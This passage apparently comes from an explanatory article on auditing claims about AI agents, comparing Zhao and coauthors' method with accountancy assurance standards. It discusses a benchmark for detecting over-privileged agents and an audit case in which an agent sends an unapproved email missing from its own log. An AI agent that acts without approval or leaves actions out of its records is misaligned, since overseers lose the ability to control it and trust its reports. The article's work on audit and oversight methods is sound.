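| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

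The last claim concerns agents that have more permissions than their task needs. Zhao illustrates it with CatchBench, a benchmark by some of the same authors. CatchBench contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores detection methods with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls as misses or false alarms increase.

A set of five rules scored 0.654 overall, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. Their best score was 0.961, but on that same source a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so the high score owes more to how the dataset was built than to the quality of the rules. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.961, sign it and register it in a public log.

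### What accountants already do

Most of the method comes from accountancy. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, such as a company's statement about its emissions or its computer systems. Before accepting the work, the accountant must confirm that suitable criteria exist and expect to obtain the necessary evidence. In Zhao's case, P-7 provides the criteria and the three logs provide the evidence.

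The standard also requires the accountant and the client to agree on the terms in writing, and the accountant may not accept a change without a reasonable justification. If the terms do change, the accountant may not disregard evidence from before the change, so the firm could not exclude tx-23 by redefining approval halfway through the audit. The criteria must also be neutral, which gives the accountant grounds to object to a policy that the firm wrote to leave out its most troublesome emails.

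Zhao takes the difference between occurrence and completeness from another standard, ISA 315. The accountancy body ACCA explains that occurrence means recorded events really happened. Completeness means the same as it does for any other log. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an email from the agent's log and looks for its delivery at the gateway. The test for completeness is the only one that exposes the fourth email, because the auditor starts with the gateway's deliveries and looks for each one in the agent's log.

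Accountants have an equivalent of "undecidable". If they can't obtain enough evidence and a qualified conclusion would not be adequate, the standard requires them to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement.

Zhao leaves out several things that a professional engagement would have to address, including materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to affect the people who rely on the report. Under Zhao's rule, one unapproved email refutes the claim, whether the agent sent a lunch menu to a caterer or a client's file to a newspaper. The rule follows from the word "every", but a customer would want to know which of the two happened.

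Sampling also limits what an audit can show. Zhao's rule demands certainty about every email, whereas an accountant who gives "reasonable assurance" only has to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Suppose the gateway lists 1,000 deliveries and the auditor checks 100 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 lacked a grant, the chance of missing all of them would be below 1 per cent. If only one lacked a grant, the auditor would miss it 90 per cent of the time. Finding a grant for all 100 would therefore be poor evidence that the firm never skips approval, though good evidence that it rarely does so.

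The method also has no rule on who may act as auditor, so anyone could fill in Zhao's worksheet, including the team that runs the agent. The IAASB's standard allows accountants to accept an engagement only if they have no reason to doubt that they can meet the ethical requirements, including independence. An accountant would probably need a specialist to interpret OAuth logs, and would have to check that person's competence and objectivity. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on external experts for assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

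Zhao and coauthors say they have not tested the method. They suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting fields or whole logs and re-signing the shortened logs. Auditors would then judge whether violations had occurred, and the researchers would count the correct verdicts and the false reports of a violation, and time each check.
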